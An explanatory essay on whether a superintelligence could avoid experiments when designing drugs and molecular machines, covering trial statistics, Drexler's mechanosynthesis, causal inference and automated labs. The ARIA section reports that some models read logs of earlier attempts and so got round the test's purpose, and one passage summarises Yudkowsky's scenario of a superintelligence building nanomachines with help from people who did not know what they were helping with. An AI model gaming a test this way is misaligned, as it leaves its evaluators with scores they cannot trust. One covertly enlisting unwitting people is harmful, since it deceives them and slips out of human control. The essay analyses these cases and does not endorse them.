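All of these drugs had looked promising in laboratory tests, and most had worked in animals. The low figure for Phase 2 suggests that the most common problem is a wrong idea of what drives the disease, which can lead researchers to design a perfect molecule that doesn't help because it blocks the wrong protein.

Better use of existing data improves the odds of developing a successful drug. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. People born with a weakened version of a gene show roughly what a drug against its protein might do. A superintelligence could presumably find many more of these natural experiments. It would still have less evidence about targets that rarely vary between people, or about whether a drug taken late in life could reverse existing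 damage.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs designed with AI up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 had succeeded, or about 88%, well above the usual rate. Four of ten had succeeded in Phase 2. With so few trials, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so this is no evidence of an improvement on the usual 29%. The pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but is not yet much better at identifying which targets matter.

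Later results are mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. AI had helped choose both the drug's target and its molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result. The same year, Recursion dropped a drug that its AI platform had picked out for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

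The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based calculations of binding as well as machine learning, so not everyone would call it an AI drug. Its target was also a fairly safe choice, since an approved psoriasis drug already acted on the same protein.

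If AI-designed drugs kept their success rates of 88% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, and then did as well as other drugs in the later stages, about 18% would reach patients. That would be more than double the industry's rate, but more than four in five would still fail in human trials.

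## Could working molecular machines be designed without trial and error?

A drug designer has to work with whatever evolution put into the human body, but someone who designs a machine from scratch can choose parts whose behavior is easy to calculate. The American engineer Eric Drexler based his case for molecular machines on this freedom. It is probably the best argument that a designer can avoid things nobody can compute.

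### Drexler's proposal

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described factories with moving parts only a few nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) across. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. In Drexler's factories, tiny arms would press reactive molecules against a growing object at chosen points. He called this mechanosynthesis. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares the result to a very fast 3D printer that could make many ordinary products atom by atom. Drexler now calls the technology atomically precise manufacturing. "Nanotechnology" is a much broader term that, as Open Philanthropy points out, also covers carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, which don't offer a programmable way to manufacture large objects.

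Nobody could build such a factory in 1992, and nobody can now. Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, the study of machines that can be analyzed with present science but not built with present tools. An ordinary engineer wants a cheap or powerful design and so works fairly close to the limits. An exploratory engineer only wants to show that some design would work, and so can sacrifice performance to make the analysis easier. Drexler therefore chose stiff materials such as diamond, simple parts such as gears and bearings, and a vacuum instead of water. He also left margins wide enough to absorb errors from approximate calculations.

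Heat, for example, makes any small arm tremble. The typical size of the tremble is

σ = √(kT / s),

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the arm's stiffness. Suppose an arm has to put an atom in one place, and the nearest wrong places are 0.15 nanometers away on either side, so it misses if it strays by more than 0.075. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter trembles by about 0.02 nanometers and misses once in 4,400 tries. Making it four times as stiff halves the tremble, and it then misses only about once in six trillion tries.

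Suppose the stiffness is really 30 newtons per meter, not the calculated 40. The arm will miss about once in six billion tries, a thousand times as often as the designer expected but still very rarely. The calculation didn't have to be accurate because the design had a large margin for error.

Drexler had made a similar argument about proteins in 1981. He reasoned that even if it is extremely hard to predict how natural proteins fold, an engineer can choose to work only with proteins that fold predictably. In 2003 David Baker's group designed a protein called Top7 with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure matched the design to within about the width of an atom. This was 17 years before AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of natural proteins comparably well. The group's program drew on the measured structures of other proteins, so the success didn't come from calculation alone.

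Wide margins protect a designer who has misjudged the size of an effect. They give much less protection if the designer has left an effect out, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. A tool that reaches exactly the right spot may still react wrongly.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a soccer-ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the spot where it happens, and that controlling them all would take more tiny fingers than there is room for, since the fingers are made of atoms too. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atom they were carrying.

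In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, already join molecules in a controlled order without a finger for every atom. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would be dry and use no enzymes. Smalley then doubted that pushing two molecules together would produce the intended reaction without something like an enzyme to guide it.

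The ribosome is a good answer to the most general form of Smalley's objection. It doesn't show which reactions would work in a dry machine made of diamond, and in 2003 there were hardly any measurements that could.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reported on the question at the request of Congress. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of Drexler's proposed machines, although these could be calculated in theory. The committee did not call the machines impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models.

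### What experimenters have achieved

In 1990 two IBM physicists spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms by dragging them across a nickel surface with the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. The microscope forms images by measuring a tiny current between its sharp tip and a surface. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so this was much easier than building something solid. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back.

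Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wanted to put Drexler's ideas into practice, concentrated on diamond. They used a computer to design a tool that would place two carbon atoms at a time. The tool was a small cage of carbon atoms, with germanium atoms to hold the pair, because carbon detaches more easily from germanium than from other carbon.

The blogger titotal describes what happened next in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five in one set of simulations, but succeeded every time in a later, more elaborate set. No experiment settled which result was right. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began working with diamond in 2008, but after ten months it had only a few poor images of the surface. Clean diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and a damaged microscope tip is fairly easy to repair on silicon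 but not on diamond. The group switched to silicon, and the project faded out. The calculations had covered the tool and did not predict that the surface would be so hard to image.

The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has since got much further. Freitas and Merkle coauthored its main papers, which the overview *Mechanosynthesis* connects with their two decades of theoretical work. Experimenters rarely know how the atoms at the end of a microscope tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) dealt with this old problem by standing cage-shaped molecules on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule served both as a tip of known structure and as a tool that could react with the chip.

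In 27 of 28 trials, the tool removed a single chosen hydrogen atom from the chip with no current flowing. The team had calculated that the reaction would happen by itself if the tool came close enough. To find the right distance, the team moved the tool 200 picometers (trillionths of a meter) towards the chip, then another 50 picometers at a time until something changed.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a similar setup to build with carbon. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, and pressed a tool carrying two carbon atoms against it. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and also joined pairs into longer chains:

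| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The tool is a carbon cage with a germanium atom, much like the ones Freitas and Merkle designed on computers long before anyone could make them. This is a success for exploratory engineering. It also makes some of titotal's pessimism outdated, since he had called this line of research "fairly dead" and said that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard.

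However, the calculations poorly predicted how reliably the tool would work. When the experimenters pull the tool away, it leaves its carbon behind only if the carbon-germanium bond breaks before the new carbon-silicon bond. Calculations on small model molecules put the germanium bond at 5.200 electron volts and the silicon bond at 5.139, which slightly favors the silicon bond breaking first. But on the hydrogen-covered surface, the germanium bond broke nearly every time. Simulations of the whole motion, which Cowie and colleagues published alongside the results, do show the germanium bond breaking first.

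Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that, on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then designed a tool for removing silicon, with a carbon atom in place of the germanium. This increased the calculated gap between the tool's own bond and the carbon–silicon bond from 0.03 to 0.3 electron volts, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The team had also shortened the tool's legs, so the carbon atom may not fully explain the result. Still, this is how Drexler's method is supposed to work. Calculation couldn't predict the outcome when the two bonds were nearly equal in strength, so the designers chose a case where the strengths differed more.

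The Slashdot submission *Mechanosynthesis Just Got Demonstrated. Smalley's Fat Fingers Were Wrong* presents the carbon results as a refutation of Smalley. It is right about fat fingers, at least for these reactions, because a tool that holds its load by a single bond was enough. Sticky fingers were a more realistic worry, since the bond energies failed to predict whether the tool would let go. Preparing the surface carefully solved the problem in this case.

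These results are still very far from a factory, and nobody has yet built even a single gear this way. The carbon work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, on a flat surface, with people choosing every move. All the results come from preprints by one company, which treats the data behind the bare-silicon work as proprietary.

### A superintelligence with Internet access

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with Internet access could build advanced molecular machines using ordinary commercial laboratory services and help from people who didn't know what they were helping with. The first machines would be crude and biological, and the superintelligence would use them to build better ones. He calls this a lower bound on what such a system could do, and he relies on earlier analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve.

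*Nanosystems* supports only part of the claim that working molecular machines could be designed without trial and error. Drexler argued that a finished factory could work, but that is little evidence that the first steps towards building one would succeed without failed attempts.

titotal objects that quantum calculations are only approximate and quickly become too expensive. Another critic makes a point about missing data. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works first time, because manufacturers have measured every chip on it and published the results. Nobody has such data for the parts of molecular machines, because the parts don't exist. This critic doesn't think that experiments on other things could supply the data either, since most of what the designer needs to know is specific to the machines.

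Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He himself thought this was the least likely step on the way to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of special proteins chosen to be predictable. Ordinary machine learning then solved much of the general problem. His reply is a good reason not to call a calculation hopeless just because the obvious method would take too long. But it doesn't address the point about data, because AlphaFold was trained on an archive of measured structures, and there is no such archive for diamond gears.

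Others who defend Yudkowsky's view suggest that a superintelligence might manage with existing data by reading them more closely and noticing patterns that people have missed. A commenter who says he runs a company working towards Drexler's machines doubts that there is much left to find, and adds that some published results are wrong. He asks how the system would know which ones to believe without a laboratory. It could look for contradictions between papers, which would probably expose many errors. But this works badly where only one laboratory has done the experiment, as is so far the case for most of the CBN results.

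Better simulation is a more promising idea. A designer could use slow, accurate methods to check fast ones, then simulate a few building blocks in detail and treat them as simple components, as chip designers do with transistors. The same commenter objects that the usual fast methods leave out van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighboring molecules. He overstates this, since standard corrections exist and CBN's simulations include one. But he is right that a designer needs some way to know whether an omitted effect matters, and chip designers can rely on measurements of a great many transistors.

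The designer could also stick to cases that are easy to predict, as Drexler advises. An AI needs only one working design out of a vast number of possible ones, so a proof that most designs can't be predicted would not refute Yudkowsky. The second CBN tool shows that this approach can succeed. But the team learned that the first tool's margin was too narrow only after the calculation and several hundred attempts. Every part of the machine must also be predictable, as must the steps that make the first parts with today's equipment.

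Finally, the superintelligence could persuade a laboratory to make one well-chosen measurement. The commenter objected that no laboratory had the right equipment, but CBN now has some of it. This may be the most realistic of the suggestions, but anyone who makes it accepts that a new experiment would be needed.

In the same discussion, someone asked whether 10,000 of the best human engineers could design working nanotechnology if they had a billion years to think but couldn't run any interesting experiments. He put the chance at perhaps 40%. The commenter with the company said it was zero, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back. Both estimates were presumably guesses. A billion years may well be enough if the engineers only need to work out the consequences of known laws. But if they need facts that no existing record contains, more time won't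 help unless they can find a design that works whatever those facts are.

### Twenty steps in a row

Nobody knows how many untested steps lie between today's laboratories and a working molecular machine. Suppose there are 20, and a very good designer is 95% sure of each. If failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

To have a 95% chance of overall success, the designer would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step. With a thousand steps, each could have only about a one in 20,000 chance of failing.

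A sensible designer wouldn't let everything depend on every step, however. The odds change a great deal with the plan:

| Plan for 20 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every step must work | 36% |
| The machine still works if one step fails | 74% |
| The machine still works if two steps fail | 92% |
| Two independent designs for each step | 95% |
| Two designs for each step, but half of all failures come from a mistake they share | 59% |
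| A check after each step, with one independent retry | 95% |

With two independent designs, a step fails only if both do, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Redundancy can therefore turn a poor plan into a good one without new data. But two designs by the same designer often rely on the same calculation. If an error in that calculation causes half of the failures, the backup is useless in those cases and the plan's chance of success falls to 59%. A superintelligence could vary its designs more than a human team would, but it couldn't easily guard against a fact it had no way of knowing.

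Checking each step and repeating only those that fail takes about 21 attempts on average, compared with 40 for building two versions of every step. In CBN's experiments, the four carbon steps succeed together about 70% of the time. At the same average rate per step, a hundred steps would all succeed only about once in 6,500 tries. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues could rarely aim for a particular structure through more than about five steps. When one of their later attempts knocked an extra silicon atom loose, they saw it in the next image and removed it. The U.S. Department of Energy describes another project that builds up a microscope tip and uses it to take images at each stage, so that researchers can find and remove defects.

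A retry helps only if the failure was bad luck. If a tool works 95% of the time, a second attempt will probably succeed. But if the designer is 95% sure that the tool works at all, and it doesn't, a retry will fail in the same way. CBN's percentages are success rates that the team measured over many attempts. A designer's confidence in an untested step is mostly confidence that the step works at all, so after a failure the designer will have to change the design.

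Such a check is itself an experiment, because moving a tool 50 picometers closer until it reacts is trial and error on a very small scale. A plan that reaches 95% thanks to its checks is good evidence that reasoning can reduce the number of failed machines, but it still depends on experiments.

A machine can also check for and correct errors without sending results to a designer. When a cell copies its DNA, the copying enzyme inserts a wrong letter about once in 100,000. It removes most of these mistakes itself, and other enzymes repair most of the rest, leaving roughly one error in a billion letters. A superintelligence could try to build similar corrections into its first machines instead of waiting for results, but it would have to know beforehand what the faults would look like. Cowie and colleagues recorded 24 failures in 351 attempts. In nine, the tool picked up a neighboring hydrogen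 atom, which their simulations could explain. Eleven others happened only once each, and the team could not identify how any of them happened.

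## How few experiments would be needed, and how fast could they go?

Anyone who checks each step in building a molecular machine has to wait for the results. People have long disputed whether such waits would delay a superintelligence by days or by decades, and much of the dispute goes back to an essay Kevin Kelly wrote in late 2008.

### Thinking and waiting

In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He attributes it to people who expect a smarter-than-human AI to work out protein folding in a few hours, order some proteins by email, and have a working nanomachine two days later. Kelly thinks such an AI may well exist by 2045 and will speed up science, but he argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading everything already published. The necessary data don't exist yet, and the experiments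 that would supply them take "calendar time" because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply, begins with discoveries that people could have made long before they did. The ancient Egyptians had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, and lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through one. The reply then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose better ones. The blogger accepts that models need physical tests, but guesses that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. The post gives no calculation for these figures, but they are almost exactly right for one type of problem.

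Dario Amodei takes a position between the two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He thinks very intelligent systems would be limited by a lack of data, slow physical processes, chaotic systems, human rules and the laws of physics.

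Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He is very skeptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be so sure these bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI could devote much more thought to them than our whole civilization has. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get around many of the limits eventually.

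Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. One of their examples is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, and their developers could safely expand the trials only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever experiments affect people, as in drug testing or economic policy, and they think societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

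AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long wait must be due to how inefficiently today's systems learn from data. This is a good answer as far as learning to drive is concerned. But it takes much more data to show that a driver is safe. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, started from the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, it would have to drive about

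3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years, however quickly the cars had learned. With 10,000 cars it would take less than seven weeks, but if the design were dangerous, there would be 10,000 dangerous cars on the road. Parallel testing often saves time by exposing more people at once, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's worry.

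### Why watching is often not enough

A superintelligence might try to avoid experiments by studying enough records. Suppose a foundry has records of 1,000 metal castings. Half of the castings contain traces of an unwanted metal, and 80% of these cracked, compared with 20% of the others.

Perhaps the unwanted metal causes the cracks, in which case removing it would reduce the share of cracked castings from 50% to 20%. Or perhaps the furnace sometimes runs too hot, which cracks the castings and also melts a little metal off its lining. Then half of the castings would still crack after the metal was removed. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and records of a million more castings would not make either more likely. Recording the furnace's temperature would not help either if the heat and the metal always occurred together. Adding the metal to randomly chosen castings from a furnace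 that was not running too hot would show in an afternoon whether the metal causes the cracks.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the first with what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, and the second with whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. In Pearl's notation, the foundry's records give

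P(crack | no metal) = 20%,

but its owner wants to know

P(crack | do(no metal)),

where "do" means that someone removes the metal. This could be 20% or 50%.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows that the foundry's problem is normal. According to its causal hierarchy theorem, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it, observations fail to determine the effects of interventions in almost all causal models. "Almost all" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

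The theorem applies to a reasoner that has only the observations. Someone who also knows something about the causes can often do better, which helps when an experiment is out of the question. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of putting pregnant women under stress to see how it affects the fetus. Pearl's own example assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that an unmeasured gene may cause both smoking and cancer but has no direct effect on tar. Researchers can then measure how much smoking increases tar, and how much tar increases cancer among people who smoke equally. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer without an experiment. But the observations usually can't show whether those assumptions are true.

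Known laws are another source of causal knowledge. Astronomers can calculate how the other planets would move without Jupiter, although nobody has done that experiment. The theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle in physics than in biology, where people often don't know which parts affect which.

### Ten experiments instead of 999

Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 1,000 genes directly affect which others. If she changes one gene per experiment, in the worst case she needs 999 experiments, even if she uses earlier results to choose each one.

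Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that she can do far better if she can randomly change any number of genes at once. For N variables, she needs at most

⌊log₂N⌋ + 1

experiments, where the brackets mean rounding down. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 9.97, so the answer is ten. A million variables would take only twenty.

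The biologist can number the genes from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits. In the first experiment, she changes every gene whose first digit is 1, in the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair of genes, some experiment changes one and leaves the other alone. If the unchanged gene responds, after allowing for the remaining genes, the changed gene affects it. If it doesn't respond, either it affects the changed gene or neither affects the other, and she can tell which from another of the ten experiments. She can plan all ten in advance, so she could run them at the same time.

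Eberhardt and colleagues also prove that ten experiments are necessary in the worst case. A superintelligence that knew nothing about how the genes were connected could not be sure that nine would be enough. It might need fewer if it already had good reasons to rule out most connections.

The proof also assumes that no hidden factor affects several genes at once, that there are no feedback loops, and that the samples are representative. These are unrealistic assumptions for a cell, which is full of feedback loops. Each experiment must also include enough samples to reveal every statistical connection, so ten experiments could still involve millions of cells. And changing 500 genes at once would probably kill most of them. The savings shrink if the biologist can change only a few at a time:

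| Genes changed at once | Experiments for 1,000 genes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | About 265 |
| 50 | About 76 |
| About 500 | 10 |

A superintelligence could therefore benefit a lot from a better tool for safely changing many genes, perhaps more than from thinking further about the existing data.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers who can't afford a complete set of experiments can use Bayesian experimental design to decide which to run first. For each possible experiment, they work out how likely each result is under each hypothesis. They then calculate how much uncertainty the result would remove on average:

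expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

The method is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain, or the highest gain per dollar, update the probabilities, and repeat. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, call the size of a change in belief "Bayesian surprise", so the method in effect picks the experiment expected to be most surprising in this sense.

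Suppose one of eight ingredients has contaminated a cake, and each is equally likely to be the source. Testing a single ingredient gives an average of 0.54 bits of information, because the answer will probably be no. Testing a mixture of four gives one bit. Testing three well-chosen mixtures will identify the source, while testing one ingredient at a time could take seven tests.

The savings can also be large in real laboratories. In 2020 a team at Boston University used Bayesian methods to choose which 3D-printed shapes to crush in a search for tough ones, and needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than a search over a regular grid. In 2025 the group's leader, Keith Brown, and colleagues reviewed published comparisons of this kind and found that the typical saving was about sixfold, and tended to be greater when there were more variables to adjust. The true figure may be lower, because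 failed attempts are less likely to be published. But these systems mostly used fairly simple statistical models, and a superintelligence could compare far more hypotheses and plan many steps ahead.

But efficient designs can make it harder to notice that every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the mixing bowl contaminated the cake and also contaminates every test. All three mixtures will test positive, and the investigator will confidently blame the one ingredient that was in all of them. Testing the eight ingredients separately would have shown that something else was wrong. A sensible reasoner would therefore use some experiments to check its list of hypotheses, especially in an untested regime.

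### What free thought would save

A project with fewer experiments will usually finish sooner, but by how much depends on where the time goes. If a share p of the time goes on reasoning, and reasoning becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a computer designer who made a similar argument about processors in 1967. If reasoning takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project runs 1.56 times faster. If reasoning becomes instantaneous, the project runs only 1.67 times faster, because the other 60% of the time remains.

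Now suppose the project takes ten years. Four are reasoning, five are experiments that better methods could shorten, and one is a follow-up that nobody can shorten. Each row of the table adds another improvement to those above it:

| Improvement | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Reasoning takes no time | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Half of the five years' experiments become unnecessary | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
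| The remaining ones run five at a time | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
| These experiments take no time either | 1 year | 10 |

Kelly is right that faster thinking alone achieves rather little. Most of the gain would come from using that thinking to improve the experiments, as was argued in reply to him.

The reply describes a machine that tests compounds on plates with 1,536 wells. Each test uses only 23 nanoliters of a compound, so one drop is enough for about 2,000 tests. Smaller experiments can also be faster, because the time a molecule takes to drift through still water grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule takes about 14 hours to drift one centimeter, but only about five seconds to drift a tenth of a millimeter.

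Shrinking an experiment can also change what it measures. The reply suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of a tenth of a millimeter takes about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 seconds from the tower. But static electricity can easily outweigh gravity on a grain that small, so the experiment might mostly measure electrical forces.

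Better products can shorten tests too. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, while one with an effect of 1 needs 16. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after about nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But a trial of 32 people would probably miss a side effect that harms one person in a thousand, however well the drug worked.

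### Processes that resist

Running experiments in parallel doesn't save much time when each step has to wait for the one before. Many human cells divide about once a day in the laboratory, so growing a million cells from one takes around twenty days. Using a thousand dishes would produce a thousand times as many cells, but each dish would still take around twenty days to reach a million.

Testing for long-term toxicity is even harder to speed up. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, mostly in their teens and early twenties. Giving DES to ten times as many women would hardly have revealed the danger any sooner. Tests on mice, which live for two or three years, might have given an earlier warning. But as the London antibody trial showed, animals can differ from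 people in ways that nobody has noticed.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early indicator. Effective HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and this reduction predicts well who will stay healthy. Drug trials therefore no longer have to wait for people to fall ill or die. Amodei thinks a reliable indicator of aging may be the most important thing needed to extend human life, because researchers could then test treatments without waiting decades.

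Such an indicator could easily mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. A superintelligence could search decades of stored blood samples for signs of aging and would probably find excellent predictors of how long people live, but it would still need at least some long trials to learn whether changing those predictors also changes lifespan.

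The Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build, even though it reused an existing tunnel, and cooling its magnets takes weeks. A superintelligence could probably save years on a project like this by finding design errors early and having thousands of parts made at once. It may also save time after construction, since fusion researchers needed a decade of shots even after their laser was built.

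### AI systems as experimenters

Current AI systems can choose experiments and learn from the results, although the evidence is uneven. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so a model couldn't rely on memorized answers.

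ARIA built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model play different roles. One explores the world, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks which experiments to run, and a fourth runs them with three to six simulated instruments. When the notes get too long, another copy condenses them. This repeats for up to 24 hours or until Albert decides it has found all the laws.

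The two newest models had different strengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the causal world, while GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini only two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, where some rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

ARIA's scoring was generous because it counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong rules. A model with a 40% chance of finding every rule in one run has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three, and a real laboratory could waste years on a wrong rule. ARIA also compared the models' running times, not the number of experiments they used, so the results show that models can discover unfamiliar laws by experiment but not how few experiments they need. In early runs, some models looked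 through the logs of previous attempts. Reading old records is often a good way to avoid an experiment, but it defeated the purpose of this test, so ARIA had to shut off their access.

In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material and lost points for every experiment. Letting it write its own programs, or remember strategies from earlier runs, helped surprisingly little. In some runs, it got stuck debugging its own code.

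AI programs can also design experiments that people would not have thought of. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues have written programs that search possible arrangements of optical equipment. Krenn and Champion report that these programs found ways to entangle particles of light that no human physicist had found, and that experimenters have since carried out many of the designs. People usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. The group later wrote Theseus, a program that describes experiments as simple networks, so people can often understand its solutions immediately.

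The programs can do this because physicists know the laws of optics well enough to simulate each arrangement accurately. The programs have also designed gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than the best human designs, according to the simulations. But someone would have to build one of these detectors and wait for distant stars or black holes to collide before learning anything new about the universe from it.

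### Laboratories that run themselves

In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had tried to make 58 new compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41. Software chose the targets from calculations, proposed the recipes and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. This seemed to show that machines could greatly speed up the discovery of materials.

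A few months later, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The calculations had assumed perfectly ordered crystals, in which each type of metal atom has its own positions. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the critics thought the metal atoms were probably mixed at random, which would make the products versions of known compounds. The software had also misread some X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown it could carry out syntheses by itself. It probably had, but if a laboratory can't identify materials correctly as fast as it makes them, speeding up synthesis may also produce more mistakes.

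More recent projects have reported gains that are easier to check. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University improved a robotic laboratory for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow in different colors. Earlier versions mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. The new version continuously changes the mixture as it flows through a tube and measures it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, with less material, because the equipment no longer sits idle while reactions finish. The reactions themselves are no faster.

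In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The model designed the experiments, a largely automated laboratory ran them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded some of the materials, and the companies demonstrated the savings for only one protein. The six rounds included more than 36,000 different mixtures, so the project saved time mainly by running thousands of cheap experiments at once.

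## What can be foreseen about an action or artifact that is the first of its kind?

GPT-5 could try 36,000 mixtures because a bad one wasted only a drop of liquid. Some acts can't be rehearsed on such a small scale, because the smallest informative trial is already most of the act. The planner may not know the laws that hold in the new conditions, may not have computed what the known laws imply there, or may lack some fact about the site. Smaller tests can remove some of this ignorance, but how much depends on what changes with scale.

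### When a small test is enough

In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude predicted the drag on ships by towing small models through a tank. The waves that a hull makes depend on

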